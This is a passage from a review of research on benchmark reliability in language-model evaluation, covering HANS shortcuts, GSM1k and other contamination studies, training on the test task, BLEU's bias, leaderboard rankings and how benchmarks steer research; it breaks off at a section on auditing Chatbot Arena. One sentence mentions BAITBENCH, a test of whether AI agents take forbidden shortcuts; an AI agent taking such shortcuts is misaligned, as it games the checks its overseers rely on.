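A model that uses both sentences can still take a shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test designed to detect three related shortcuts. In one item, the first sentence is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the second is "The doctor paid the actor." The second does not follow from the first, so a model that answers "follows" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second will get the item wrong. This rule works well on MNLI, whose training set has 2,158 pairs that support it and only 261 that contradict it.

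McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 sentence pairs in HANS from templates. The shortcuts give the right label for half of the pairs and the wrong label for the rest. BERT scored 84% on MNLI after training on it. On HANS, BERT and three older models were nearly always right when the shortcuts were right. When the shortcuts were wrong, the models mostly scored below 10%, while random guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swap the subject and the object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

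HANS is harder than MNLI for people too, but they evidently weren't using the shortcuts. Crowdworkers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, but their accuracy on HANS was about the same whichever label was correct. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS.

To test whether BERT was unable to handle word order at all, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the MNLI training data, an increase of about 8%. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI score stayed at 84%. The model could learn to handle word order, but MNLI contained too few examples that required it.

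This extra training also improved BERT's results on a separate dataset of comparisons, dramatically for short sentences. In other cases BERT seems to have picked up a new shortcut. When McCoy and colleagues removed passive examples in which the second sentence follows from the first from the training data, BERT scored 0% on examples of that kind, probably because all the passive examples it had trained on had the opposite label. HANS has been public since 2019, so later models may have had similar training. A high HANS score from one of them is therefore hard to interpret unless its developers can rule that out.

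All four models had learned the task from MNLI's training pairs. Large language models usually answer benchmark questions without such training, so they have less opportunity to pick up one dataset's quirks. However, the text they were trained on may contain the test questions.

### Freshly written twins

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, which OpenAI published in 2021. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI commissioned a matching set of 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k. In one, Lee buys six shares at $40 each, and the model must work out the price at which he should sell them to make $24. People wrote all the problems without help from language models, and the researchers kept them private at first so that no model could train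 on them.

Comparing scores on GSM1k and GSM8K is useful only if the two tests are equally hard. Zhang and colleagues matched them on the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. They also showed people four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem, and people picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In a 15-minute contest, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. GSM1k may therefore be slightly easier, but only 14 people took part and the difference is well within the noise. Zhang and colleagues also report that two models from before GSM8K's publication each scored about the same on both tests. One of them, GPT-2, solved under 1% of the problems on either, so its scores are little evidence that the tests are equally hard.

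They tested about 60 models, all with a standard prompt that includes five solved examples from GSM8K's training set. They repeated the test with a prompt that uses different examples and a different answer format. The table shows the scores of eight models in percent, and how many points each lost on the new problems. A minus sign means the model did better on them.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Loss | Loss with the other prompt |
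|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

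For a model that scores around 75%, the standard error of the drop in score is about 1.7 points, so a drop of 6 points or more is very unlikely to be due to chance. Phi and Mistral models scored lower in almost every size and version, while the scores of the leading models of the time stayed about the same.

The individual figures are less reliable than the overall pattern because they change with the prompt. Phi-3 Medium did worse on the new problems only with the standard prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse only with the other prompt, although a version from a month later did 1.4 points better on the new problems. DeepSeek's mathematics model scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 76.0% with the other, and went from doing 3 points better on the new problems to doing 6 points worse. Math-Shepherd is the most convincing case in the table because it did over 7 points worse on the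 new problems with both prompts.

Memorised answers explain only some of the losses. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to the text of the GSM8K test set, assuming that models give higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Models that gave the text a higher probability tended to lose more, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd gave the text a fairly low probability despite its large loss. The researchers suggest that its training may have exposed it to the correct chains of reasoning but not the problems themselves. Developers could also have trained on similar problems, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K. Llemma's developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, yet the Llemma models did about as well on the new test as on GSM8K.

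The leading models' similar scores on the old and new problems don't show that their training data was clean. Memorising an answer doesn't raise a model's score if it can already solve the problem, and GPT-4o could solve 93% of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that didn't score lower on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company would have kept the test out of the training data for its largest model alone. They think it more likely that the model was good enough to solve the problems without the leaked answers.

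Even the models whose scores fell could do a lot of arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. Phi-2's GSM8K score was too high, but most of it reflected real ability.

### Adding the test to the training data

Researchers can measure how much a leak raises scores by creating one deliberately. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, trained small models on reworded test questions from three benchmarks. In a GSM8K problem about Janet's ducks, for example, "lay 16 eggs per day" became "produce 16 eggs each day", and the numbers stayed the same. After this training, the models scored about as well as GPT-4. Llama 2 13B's score rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, and CodeLlama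 13B's score rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval.

This is close to the largest effect a leak could have. The models were trained on a reworded version of the entire test, and for MMLU they were trained on it 16 times. An accidentally leaked test would usually be a tiny part of the training text.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on ordinary text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems for which the model must write out a solution. Up to 10 copies hardly changed the scores, but at around 100 copies they rose sharply. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text, far more than a stray web page would contribute.

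The models had memorized the solutions. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell to almost zero, about the same as for models trained without the leak. Making the models choose their words more randomly also made it harder for them to reproduce the solutions, and at one high dose it cut the score by a factor of 40. The effect was largest for long solutions, because one wrong word can make the rest go wrong.

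Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on reworded questions did help their models answer the originals. Model size probably explains much of the difference. Llama 2 13B is about 40 times as large as the biggest model that Schaeffer and colleagues trained, and it had already learned from earlier training that "lay" and "produce" can mean the same thing in a sentence about ducks. If so, a reworded test will detect memorised answers in a small model but may not detect them in a large one.

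Schaeffer and colleagues found that further training on fresh data weakened the effect of a leak, and that the larger models in their comparison lost the advantage more readily. But the effect doesn't always disappear. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated an earlier experiment by Bordt and colleagues, in which answers from seven benchmarks appeared in the training data between 4 and 144 times each. The answers repeated 144 times still made a statistically significant difference after further training on five times the amount of text usually recommended for a model of that size.

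Leaks can also be hard to recognise. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take forbidden shortcuts, notes that related examples may end up in both the training and the test data, and that searches for matching text miss near-duplicates. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched all the data used in the later stages of training Olmo 3, an open model, for items with the same content as a test item but different wording. They then trained Olmo 3 and Qwen models on such duplicates. The models improved on other questions from the same benchmark, including ones with no duplicate in the training data, but not on related benchmarks. Items that merely resembled the test questions had no such effect. In realistic amounts, the reworded duplicates could help with those other questions as much as exact copies did.

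This result makes the evidence from newly written matching tests harder to interpret. If leaked questions also help with unseen questions of the same style, a model trained on leaked GSM8K questions might also score too high on GSM1k. The drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k would then understate how much the leak inflated the GSM8K score.

### Leaks that were already there

In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched the published training data of language models for the programs most similar to the correct solutions to two coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP. They compared both text and structure, so that renaming a variable would not hide a match. One of the models, StarCoderBase, was trained on a large public collection of code whose makers had tried to remove both tests, but the search still found a perfect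 match for about a fifth of the problems in each test.

StarCoderBase solved 72% of the MBPP problems in the tenth with the closest matches in its training data and 22% in the tenth with the most distant ones. Difficulty could explain such a gap, because common programs are also likely to be easy. Riddell and colleagues checked this with CodeGen-NL, a model trained on different data. StarCoderBase solved 71% of the 104 MBPP problems with a perfect match in its data, while CodeGen-NL solved only 11.5% of them, compared with 19.6% of the whole test. The matched problems were therefore not easier in general. The same check doesn't work for HumanEval, because most of the problems with a match in CodeGen-NL's data also had one in StarCoderBase's.

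A match is not always a leaked answer, though. One MBPP problem asks for a function that counts the positive numbers in a list. Its "perfect" match was a program that counts numbers of zero or less for another purpose, but was treated as identical because it has the same structure. Such loops are common, and a model that has learned to write them from ordinary code has learned something useful. StarCoderBase also failed some problems even though its training data held ten or more similar solutions, because the hard part was understanding the question.

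Removing the perfect matches cut StarCoderBase's MBPP score from 41.6% to 33.8%. With a looser definition of a match, its lead over the Pythia model shrank from 23.8 points to 13.9. The order of the three models stayed the same, but three models are too few to say much about rankings. Researchers have also found contamination in newer coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified.

### Practising the task

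A developer can raise a score without any test question in the training data. *Training on the Test Task* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) uses its title phrase for any training that draws on knowledge of what the test will require. For example, a developer might include question-and-answer exercises in the training text, or choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark results. Training on conversations from Chatbot Arena to do well there is similar.

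They compared 56 base models, which are models before the final training that turns them into chatbots. From late 2023, developers' reports begin to mention this sort of preparation, so the researchers divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023. Newer models also tend to have had more computing power, and the comparison has to allow for that. They fitted the equation

A = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

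where A is a model's accuracy, r is the score from guessing, and C is the computing power used in training. The accuracy stays at r until log C reaches a threshold c, and then rises at a rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then gave all 56 models the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a great deal, some from the level of guessing, while newer ones improved little. The newer models' lead became small and statistically insignificant on both tests. As a check, the researchers trained some of the older models on the task and left others alone, which created a similar lead. They then removed that lead by training both groups.

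Leaked answers can't easily explain the newer models' lead on MMLU, because the lead depended on the question format and memorised answers should have helped in either format. ARC and HellaSwag are also multiple-choice tests, but evaluators usually don't show the model a list of options. They calculate how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question, and take the most probable as its choice. The newer models had no significant lead on these tests in that format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options with the letters A to D, as MMLU does, the newer models had a large lead. When they removed the letters from MMLU, the newer models' lead there disappeared. The newer models were mainly better at answering questions with lettered options, and there was little sign that they knew more.

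Giving every model the same extra training also changed the rankings. Models moved by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and one moved by 21. Before the extra training, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 and the research model Pythia at the same computing power. Afterwards, the three model families scored about the same when computing power was equal. The apparent improvement since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of computing power shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

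The same pattern appears among models trained specifically for mathematical reasoning. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied variants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that beat the base model by an average of 27 points in published results. They gave the base model and its variants the same preparation, which needs only one question with a known answer. After training on that question, the model answers each test question many times and is rewarded for giving its most frequent answer. This nearly eliminated the lead, and the base model overtook several variants. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, stayed ahead.

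The preparation uses the test questions without their answers, so Wang and Heckel checked whether the models were just fitting those questions. They prepared models on half of a test and scored them on the other half, and the results were almost the same.

They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. But the base model may also have caught up because the preparation taught it what the variants had already learned. Rewarding a model for its most frequent answer is a way of training it to reason, and several of the variants owe their scores to related methods. The result does show that this learning took little training, and that the published gap was a poor measure of which model had more potential.

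Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues face a similar objection on GSM8K. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems should make a model better at mathematics, so the older models may have caught up by learning a skill the newer ones already had. The newer models' original lead would then be real, since someone who used the models as released would have got more right answers from the newer ones.

### Which of these count as teaching to the test

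Leaked answers are the clearest case of teaching to the test if they raise the score. Llemma's training data contained a few GSM8K problems, but this contamination doesn't seem to have raised its score.

Practice with a test's format distorts the score when the test is supposed to measure something else. People quote MMLU scores as evidence of knowledge, so points gained from handling lettered options better are misleading. Distortion is harder to identify in mathematics, because practice problems can also teach the subject, even while the score falls. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained their heavily contaminated models on MATH's separate training set, the models got worse at predicting the test solutions, apparently because they forgot what they had memorised. Yet in 14 of 17 conditions, this training improved their predictions on problems with changed numbers, which they had never trained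 on.

A model can also score below its ability because it hasn't been trained for the task. In Wang and Heckel's tests, base models at first did badly on a clinical diagnosis benchmark, but after the same kind of training they were about as accurate as doctors. For a hospital that plans to adapt a model to its own records, the score after training may be more informative.

Shortcuts in the data also distort scores. BERT's MNLI score, for example, overstated its ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its developers followed the usual practice of training on the examples supplied with the benchmark, but a model could label many of those examples correctly by using the wrong rule.

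Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training a model on the test task as malpractice. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers want evaluators to give every model the same preparation before comparing them. This requires computing power, access to the models and suitable training material, which may not exist for a new or specialised test. The choice of material also matters. Wang and Heckel found that a small model's score on a mathematics test varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset used to prepare it.

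### How common it is, and who meant it

Putting 100 copies of a test into the training data shows what 100 copies do, but not how many copies a commercial model's training data contains. Most of these experiments use small, open models, because researchers have to retrain a model or search its data, and the companies behind the leading models rarely allow either. The GSM1k study did include commercial models, but only those available by mid-2024. With the standard prompt, 22 of the 63 models listed did significantly worse on the new problems, when chance alone would produce about three. This proportion can't be generalized to all models, because many of the 63 are versions of one another, and Zhang and colleagues deliberately included lesser-known models from near the top of a public leaderboard, where they might expect more inflated scores.

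Some developers openly choose training data to suit benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trains on the closest ones. Even the top documents are only moderately similar to any question, so the method does not amount to training on the answers. Other developers may train on test problems without knowing it. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 12.8% of the HumanEval problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises generated by GPT-3.5. A developer who trained on CodeAlpaca could get a higher HumanEval score without having looked at the test, and a drop on new problems would not show whether the developer had included the test problems deliberately.

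## Studies of the research literature: do benchmarks steer what gets studied?

If benchmarks steer what researchers study, they affect a whole field, whereas fitting a model to a benchmark changes only one system. Most of the evidence on steering comes from published papers and leaderboards, which researchers can use to recompute rankings, count datasets and track how methods spread or fade. One of the earliest well-documented cases is in machine translation.

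### A metric that undervalued a rival method

In the early 2000s, machine translation researchers adopted a metric called BLEU. It calculates what share of the single words in a system's output, and of the two-, three- and four-word sequences, also appear in human translations. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the output is too short.

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) shows how crude BLEU's word matching is, using a clumsy machine translation about a man boarding a plane to Miami. If punctuation marks count as words, 15 of its 18 words appear in the human translations, as do 10 of its 17 word pairs, 5 of its 16 three-word sequences and 3 of its 15 four-word sequences. These matches give it a score of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. A scrambled version beginning "which will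 he was, when taken" gets the same score because it keeps every matching sequence intact. At least 40,320 orderings of the sentence would score about as well.

To see whether this mattered in practice, they compared Systran, which translated by hand-written rules, with two statistical systems, which learned from existing translations. All three translated French records of the European Parliament into English. One statistical system had trained on 14 to 15 million words in each language. The other had trained on 1/64 of that text, and the researchers chose it because its BLEU score was just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system for fluency and for how much of the original meaning they kept. The judges rated Systran far higher than its BLEU score implied.

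Scoring by word overlap favoured the statistical systems because they built their translations from phrases in their training text, which came from the same parliamentary records as the test. Developers also routinely tuned such systems to maximise BLEU. Even when Systran expressed the meaning correctly, its wording raised its score only where it matched a human translator's. The choice of test material probably explains some of Systran's low score, and a test on text from a different source might have narrowed the gap.

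BLEU worked much better for comparing similar systems. In a 2005 US government evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, BLEU scores accounted for 87% of the variation in judges' ratings of how well meaning was preserved across the six phrase-based statistical systems, but only 14% across all seven entries. The judges ranked the seventh entry first, while BLEU ranked it sixth. People had edited that entry's output, however, so the disagreement is weak evidence about how BLEU compares rival automatic methods.

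A research group that keeps only the ideas that raise BLEU may therefore throw away good ones. Callison-Burch and colleagues mention that attempts to build in grammar and to identify the intended sense of a word had failed to raise BLEU. They suggest that these ideas might deserve re-evaluation by human judges, but don't show that they worked, or that anyone abandoned rule-based translation because of its scores. They also want to keep BLEU for tuning systems and for tracking changes to a single system. Despite BLEU's bias toward statistical systems, neural networks displaced them about a decade later, while BLEU was still the standard metric.

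### The benchmark lottery

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) examines how much a method's success depends on which tasks a benchmark happens to include. The researchers took the scores of 55 models on SuperGLUE's eight tasks. Most of the models were variants of the Transformer, the neural network design behind BERT and GPT-3, and a few used convolutions, an older design. The researchers averaged each model's scores over different subsets of the tasks and ranked the models for each subset.

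There are 70 ways to choose four tasks out of eight. Across those 70 subsets, six different models came first, and almost 60 of the 70 top-three rankings disagreed with one another.

The top-three result sounds worse than it is. With 55 models there are 157,410 possible orders for the first three places, so if several leading models have nearly equal scores, almost any change will reorder them. The winners were more stable, since 49 of the 55 models never came first on any four tasks. Some of the reshuffling may also be noise. *Position* (2026), which argues that the field should judge research by its ideas, notes that retraining with different random seeds can change scores by more than the gains papers report. Because nearly all the models were Transformers, the exercise mainly shows that the choice of tasks can decide which Transformer wins, and it can't show whether other tasks would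 have favoured a different kind of method.

Averaging also favors models that do fairly well across tasks. On Long Range Arena, a test for models that process long inputs, the model with the best total score came first on none of the five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues rank separately. A model that is excellent at one task and poor at the others has little chance of ranking first, even if a user needs only that task.

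Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, criticise the use of the ordinary average. They recalculated several leaderboards with geometric and harmonic means, which penalise weak results more heavily. Humans then rose from third place to first on SuperGLUE, and from 16th to first on GLUE. But their SuperGLUE calculation also includes two diagnostic sets that the official total leaves out. On the eight scored tasks alone, their figures give a geometric mean of 89.9 for Microsoft's DeBERTa and 89.1 for humans, so it was the extra tests rather than the new formula that moved humans into first place on SuperGLUE. This fits Dehghani and colleagues' argument that the choice of tasks matters a great deal.

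### How GLUE suited Transformers

In seven of GLUE's nine tasks, a model must judge how two texts are related (Dehghani and colleagues count only eight tasks). These tasks suit a Transformer such as BERT because it processes both texts together and can compare every word of one with every word of the other.

This advantage is real, but using it often takes too much computation. A search engine can't run a large model on a query paired with each of millions of documents, so it needs a model that can process each document separately in advance. A model that represents single texts better could therefore be more useful for search and still score lower on GLUE. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that a different set of equally practical tasks might have encouraged other designs, such as convolutional networks trained on large amounts of text.

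However, Google researchers introduced the Transformer for translation in 2017, a year before GLUE appeared, so GLUE at most helped the design spread.

Dehghani and colleagues also looked at papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, which learn from a lot of text before developers adapt them to a task. All of these papers reported GLUE results. GLUE was evidently standard among successful papers, but we can't tell from this what happened to models that did badly on it, because papers about them would seldom collect 500 citations.

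Newcomers to GLUE also had to catch up with years of know-how. Developers had discovered, for example, that training a model first on MNLI, which is similar to RTE but much larger, improves its RTE score. This became routine, and researchers began to speak of "standard GLUE tricks". Many also copied the settings of earlier successful models or started from their trained parameters. Someone with a radically new design may be unable to do any of this, and the design may score lower than a weaker one that has had more tuning.

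### Do researchers crowd onto fewer datasets?

If benchmarks lead researchers to converge, their choice of datasets should become more concentrated over time. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) tested this with Papers With Code, a community-run catalogue of machine learning research. The study analysed 26,691 papers on 133 tasks from 2015 to 2020.

Koch and colleagues measured how concentrated dataset use was within each task with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use all of a task's datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. The median task in 2020 scored 0.60, which is what a task with five datasets would score if they accounted for 55%, 25%, 10%, 5% and 5% of uses. After allowing for the size and age of each task, they estimate that concentration rose by 0.113 over the period.

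Concentration rose more slowly in NLP than in other areas, and whether it rose at all depends on the statistical model. NLP researchers were also much less likely to borrow a dataset from another task. The table gives the median across tasks in each area.

| Area | Papers that use a dataset made for another task | Datasets created for the task itself |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
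| General methods | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| NLP | 27.4% | 76.0% |

Koch and colleagues can't say why NLP is different. Its research communities are larger, which may help them produce their own datasets, and text may be easier to collect and label than images. The study offers little evidence that NLP researchers were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets. It ends in 2020, when MMLU had only just appeared, so it doesn't cover the period when companies began to test one general model on a wide range of tasks.

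Concentration isn't necessarily harmful, even where it did rise. A community has to use a benchmark for a while to find out whether it's any good, and some datasets, such as medical records, are too expensive or too private for most groups to collect.

The study's best-known finding is that twelve institutions, including Stanford, Princeton, Microsoft and Google, introduced the datasets behind more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. This figure covers all of machine learning, including image recognition, so the share for language datasets could be quite different. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, were surprised that the Linguistic Data Consortium, a major distributor of language data, was not among the twelve. They suspect that the catalogue covers machine learning better than speech, law, medicine or web search, and that it misses much of the work done in Asia.

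*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes such arrangements as a closed cycle, because the people who build AI systems also decide how to evaluate them and benefit when others adopt them. Koch and colleagues more cautiously suggest that a few institutions may be shaping the field's agenda through their datasets, but say that evidence for this is beyond the scope of their paper.

### Reviewers and the pursuit of records

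Peer review could make a popular benchmark compulsory, because reviewers decide which papers appear at conferences. According to Dehghani and colleagues, every machine learning researcher eventually hears from a reviewer that a method "was not evaluated on X" or did not set a record on Z. Authors learn to choose the datasets that reviewers expect. In 2020 EMNLP, a leading NLP conference, told its reviewers that failing to beat the state of the art was not a valid reason to reject a paper, which suggests that some had been using it as one.

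Church and Kordoni also blame reviewing for "SOTA-chasing", their name for writing papers that report record (state-of-the-art, or SOTA) scores but contribute little of lasting value. A reviewer who doesn't know an area can still check which number is highest, so a record score is a safe argument for authors who can't count on an expert reviewer. Church and Kordoni think the problem got worse when the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main scholarly society, adopted a system that relies heavily on software to match papers with reviewers and requires authors, including students, to review.

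The habit predates that system, which was new in 2021. Church complained in 2017 that the literature was "turning into a giant leaderboard".

Their other explanation is that the field lacks leadership, so benchmarks steer it instead. In the 1980s and 1990s, a few people such as Charles Wayne at DARPA chose the shared tests with long-term goals in mind. Now, Church and Kordoni argue, students who need a publication look through Papers With Code for a project likely to succeed at the next conference.

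Church and Kordoni believe that this has driven out linguists and other specialists. Some reviewers now say that hand-built resources such as FrameNet and WordNet, which record word meanings and the relations between them, no longer matter because BERT works so well. This is useful testimony from people who know the field, and it describes research falling out of favor. But the reviewers could believe that BERT works better without caring about leaderboards. Church and Kordoni also recall that many linguists at a 2014 workshop already felt unwelcome at the society's conferences. GLUE and BERT came four years later, so neither can be the original cause, although older benchmarks might be.

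Researchers have long worried that pursuing benchmark gains can push linguistic theory aside and produce better results with little explanation of why a model succeeds. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) lists this among 22 recurring concerns in its review of 257 papers on problems of evaluation, published between 1981 and 2024. The review documents the concern but doesn't measure how much theoretical work researchers gave up.

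### What current benchmarks leave out

Recent benchmarks often test agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software or websites. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 such benchmarks with the jobs Americans do. They used a language model to match a sample of the benchmark tasks to a US government list of 1,016 occupations. Two people who checked 90 of the matches agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

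The benchmark tasks are overwhelmingly about computing and mathematics, mostly programming, although this field accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. About 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples concern management. For legal work, the figures are 70% and 0.3%. Many tasks require getting information or working with computers, but few require dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

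Wang and colleagues attribute this mainly to convenience. A programming task is easy to state and software can check the answer, whereas a manager's goals are often vague and the results may take months to appear. They also acknowledge a better reason, that an agent that can program may be useful in many other fields. Counting tasks can't show how much of the imbalance that reason justifies.

Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of work. None of the 43 benchmarks covers more fields and skills than GDPval, in which experts grade work from a range of occupations. *JobBench* (2026) also lists PRBench, which tests legal and financial reasoning, and the Remote Labor Index, which uses complete freelance projects. The paper criticises all three for choosing tasks mainly by their economic value.

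To show that benchmarks steer research, a study would also have to examine what developers train their agents to do. Developers train many agents in environments such as simulated websites and offices, which they could build to resemble the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues write that benchmarks shape the tasks on which agents train, but they counted benchmarks and did not examine any training environments. Their claim is plausible because some developers already select training text for its similarity to benchmark questions.

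The evidence on neglected languages also doesn't isolate the influence of benchmarks. GLUE and SuperGLUE cover only English, and the later XTREME and XGLUE cover 40 and 19 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Shavrina and Malykh point out that many of XTREME's human scores are extrapolated from other languages, so comparisons between models and people in those languages mean little. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025), in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, argue that the field's obsession with tables of scores worsens social inequalities. But researchers who want to work on a small language also face a shortage of text, money and trained speakers, so a list of the languages in each benchmark doesn't show how much of the neglect is due to the benchmarks. The list also provides no evidence about speed or compactness, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expect leaderboards to neglect.

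### Did the favoured methods win on merit?

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, make the broadest case that benchmarks narrowed the field. They use interviews and computational analyses to trace how AI research came to concentrate on ever-larger deep learning models. They call the result an "epistemic monoculture", in which nearly everyone pursues knowledge in the same way. They credit it with great achievements but say it has held back work on explaining models, preventing ethical harms and reducing environmental impact.

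*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises how Koch and Peterson think this happened. Benchmarks reward a few measurable qualities, above all accuracy, and deep learning models reliably become more accurate when developers make them larger. Other approaches, such as Bayesian networks and support vector machines, don't improve as reliably with size and faded quickly after about 2014. They argue that when only record accuracy earns a prestigious publication, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

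Deep learning may have won because it was better, but benchmarks seem to have helped persuade researchers of that. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) recounts that most machine learning researchers didn't expect it to succeed, because they considered deep networks theoretically inelegant and impractical to compute, a problem that graphics processors later solved. In 2012, a network called AlexNet achieved a breakthrough error rate on ImageNet. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), says that deep learning carried a stigma and that only striking results on a familiar benchmark began to change minds. He thinks the change might have taken many more years without such benchmarks.

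Wilson and the critics therefore agree that benchmarks steered the field toward deep learning, but they disagree about whether that was a good direction. In Wilson's account, a benchmark broke up a consensus and led researchers to judge an unpopular method on its merits. Callison-Burch and colleagues wanted human judges to do much the same for ideas whose value BLEU had failed to detect.

A very large number of people now use deep learning to translate, transcribe and write programs, so its success can hardly be an artefact of one test. ImageNet accuracy alone couldn't prove that the method was better in any wider sense, because it is itself a benchmark score. Church and Kordoni, who dislike leaderboards, cite a search evaluation in which language models such as BERT beat other neural networks, which in turn beat traditional methods. That evaluation wasn't part of GLUE, although search, like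 much of GLUE, involves matching two texts.

Dehghani and colleagues raise a harder objection. Once a method becomes popular, more researchers work on it and tune it, and its results improve. They ask how much progress the same effort, talent and computing power would have produced with a different class of models. If a rival received a hundredth of the investment, we can infer little from its poor results today about how well it could have performed. This argument is hard to refute, but by itself it is no reason to think that any particular rival would have done better.

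In *A Diachronic Analysis of Paradigm Shifts in NLP Research*, Pramanick, Hou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the influences on NLP research by analyzing its literature with causal discovery, which infers cause and effect from patterns in data. They conclude that tasks and methods drive research most, followed by datasets, and that metrics have minimal impact. This is evidence against the idea that metrics steer the field. It is weaker evidence against the influence of benchmarks as a whole, because a benchmark combines a metric with a task and a dataset, and some of its influence may appear in the analysis as the influence of the task.

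Methods also influence tasks. *Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes how researchers recast many tasks into forms that pretrained models handle well, such as answering questions about a passage. Tasks can therefore come to fit the leading models closely after those models have already become dominant.

None of these studies compares the field with and without its benchmarks. Researchers working on pretrained language models adopted GLUE as a standard so quickly that no comparable group carried on without it. Computing power, training data and company funding grew during the same years, so a change in methods after 2018 has several possible causes. Research that benchmarks discouraged is also hard to count, because a student who drops an idea that won't top a leaderboard usually doesn't publish a paper about it.

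Research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, offers the closest comparison. Dehghani and colleagues report that this field has several popular datasets but no agreed way to divide them, no standard metric and no accepted ranking of models. Deep learning spread there anyway, which suggests that a field can converge on it without a shared leaderboard. Without a standard, however, researchers tend to find test conditions that suit their own models, and in one case the ranking of the same methods changed when the metric changed. The comparison is rough, because researchers in this field can borrow methods from language and image research, where leaderboards are well established.

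## Audits of leaderboards in use

Papers leave out much of the important information about the leaderboards on which companies now compete, such as how many versions of a model a developer tried before publishing a score. Auditors have to collect records from a working leaderboard or recheck its test questions by hand to find this information. The fullest audits are of Chatbot Arena and the coding benchmark SWE-bench. In both cases the auditors had a stake in the outcome, so their evidence needs to be judged separately from their conclusions.

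### How the auditors studied Chatbot Arena

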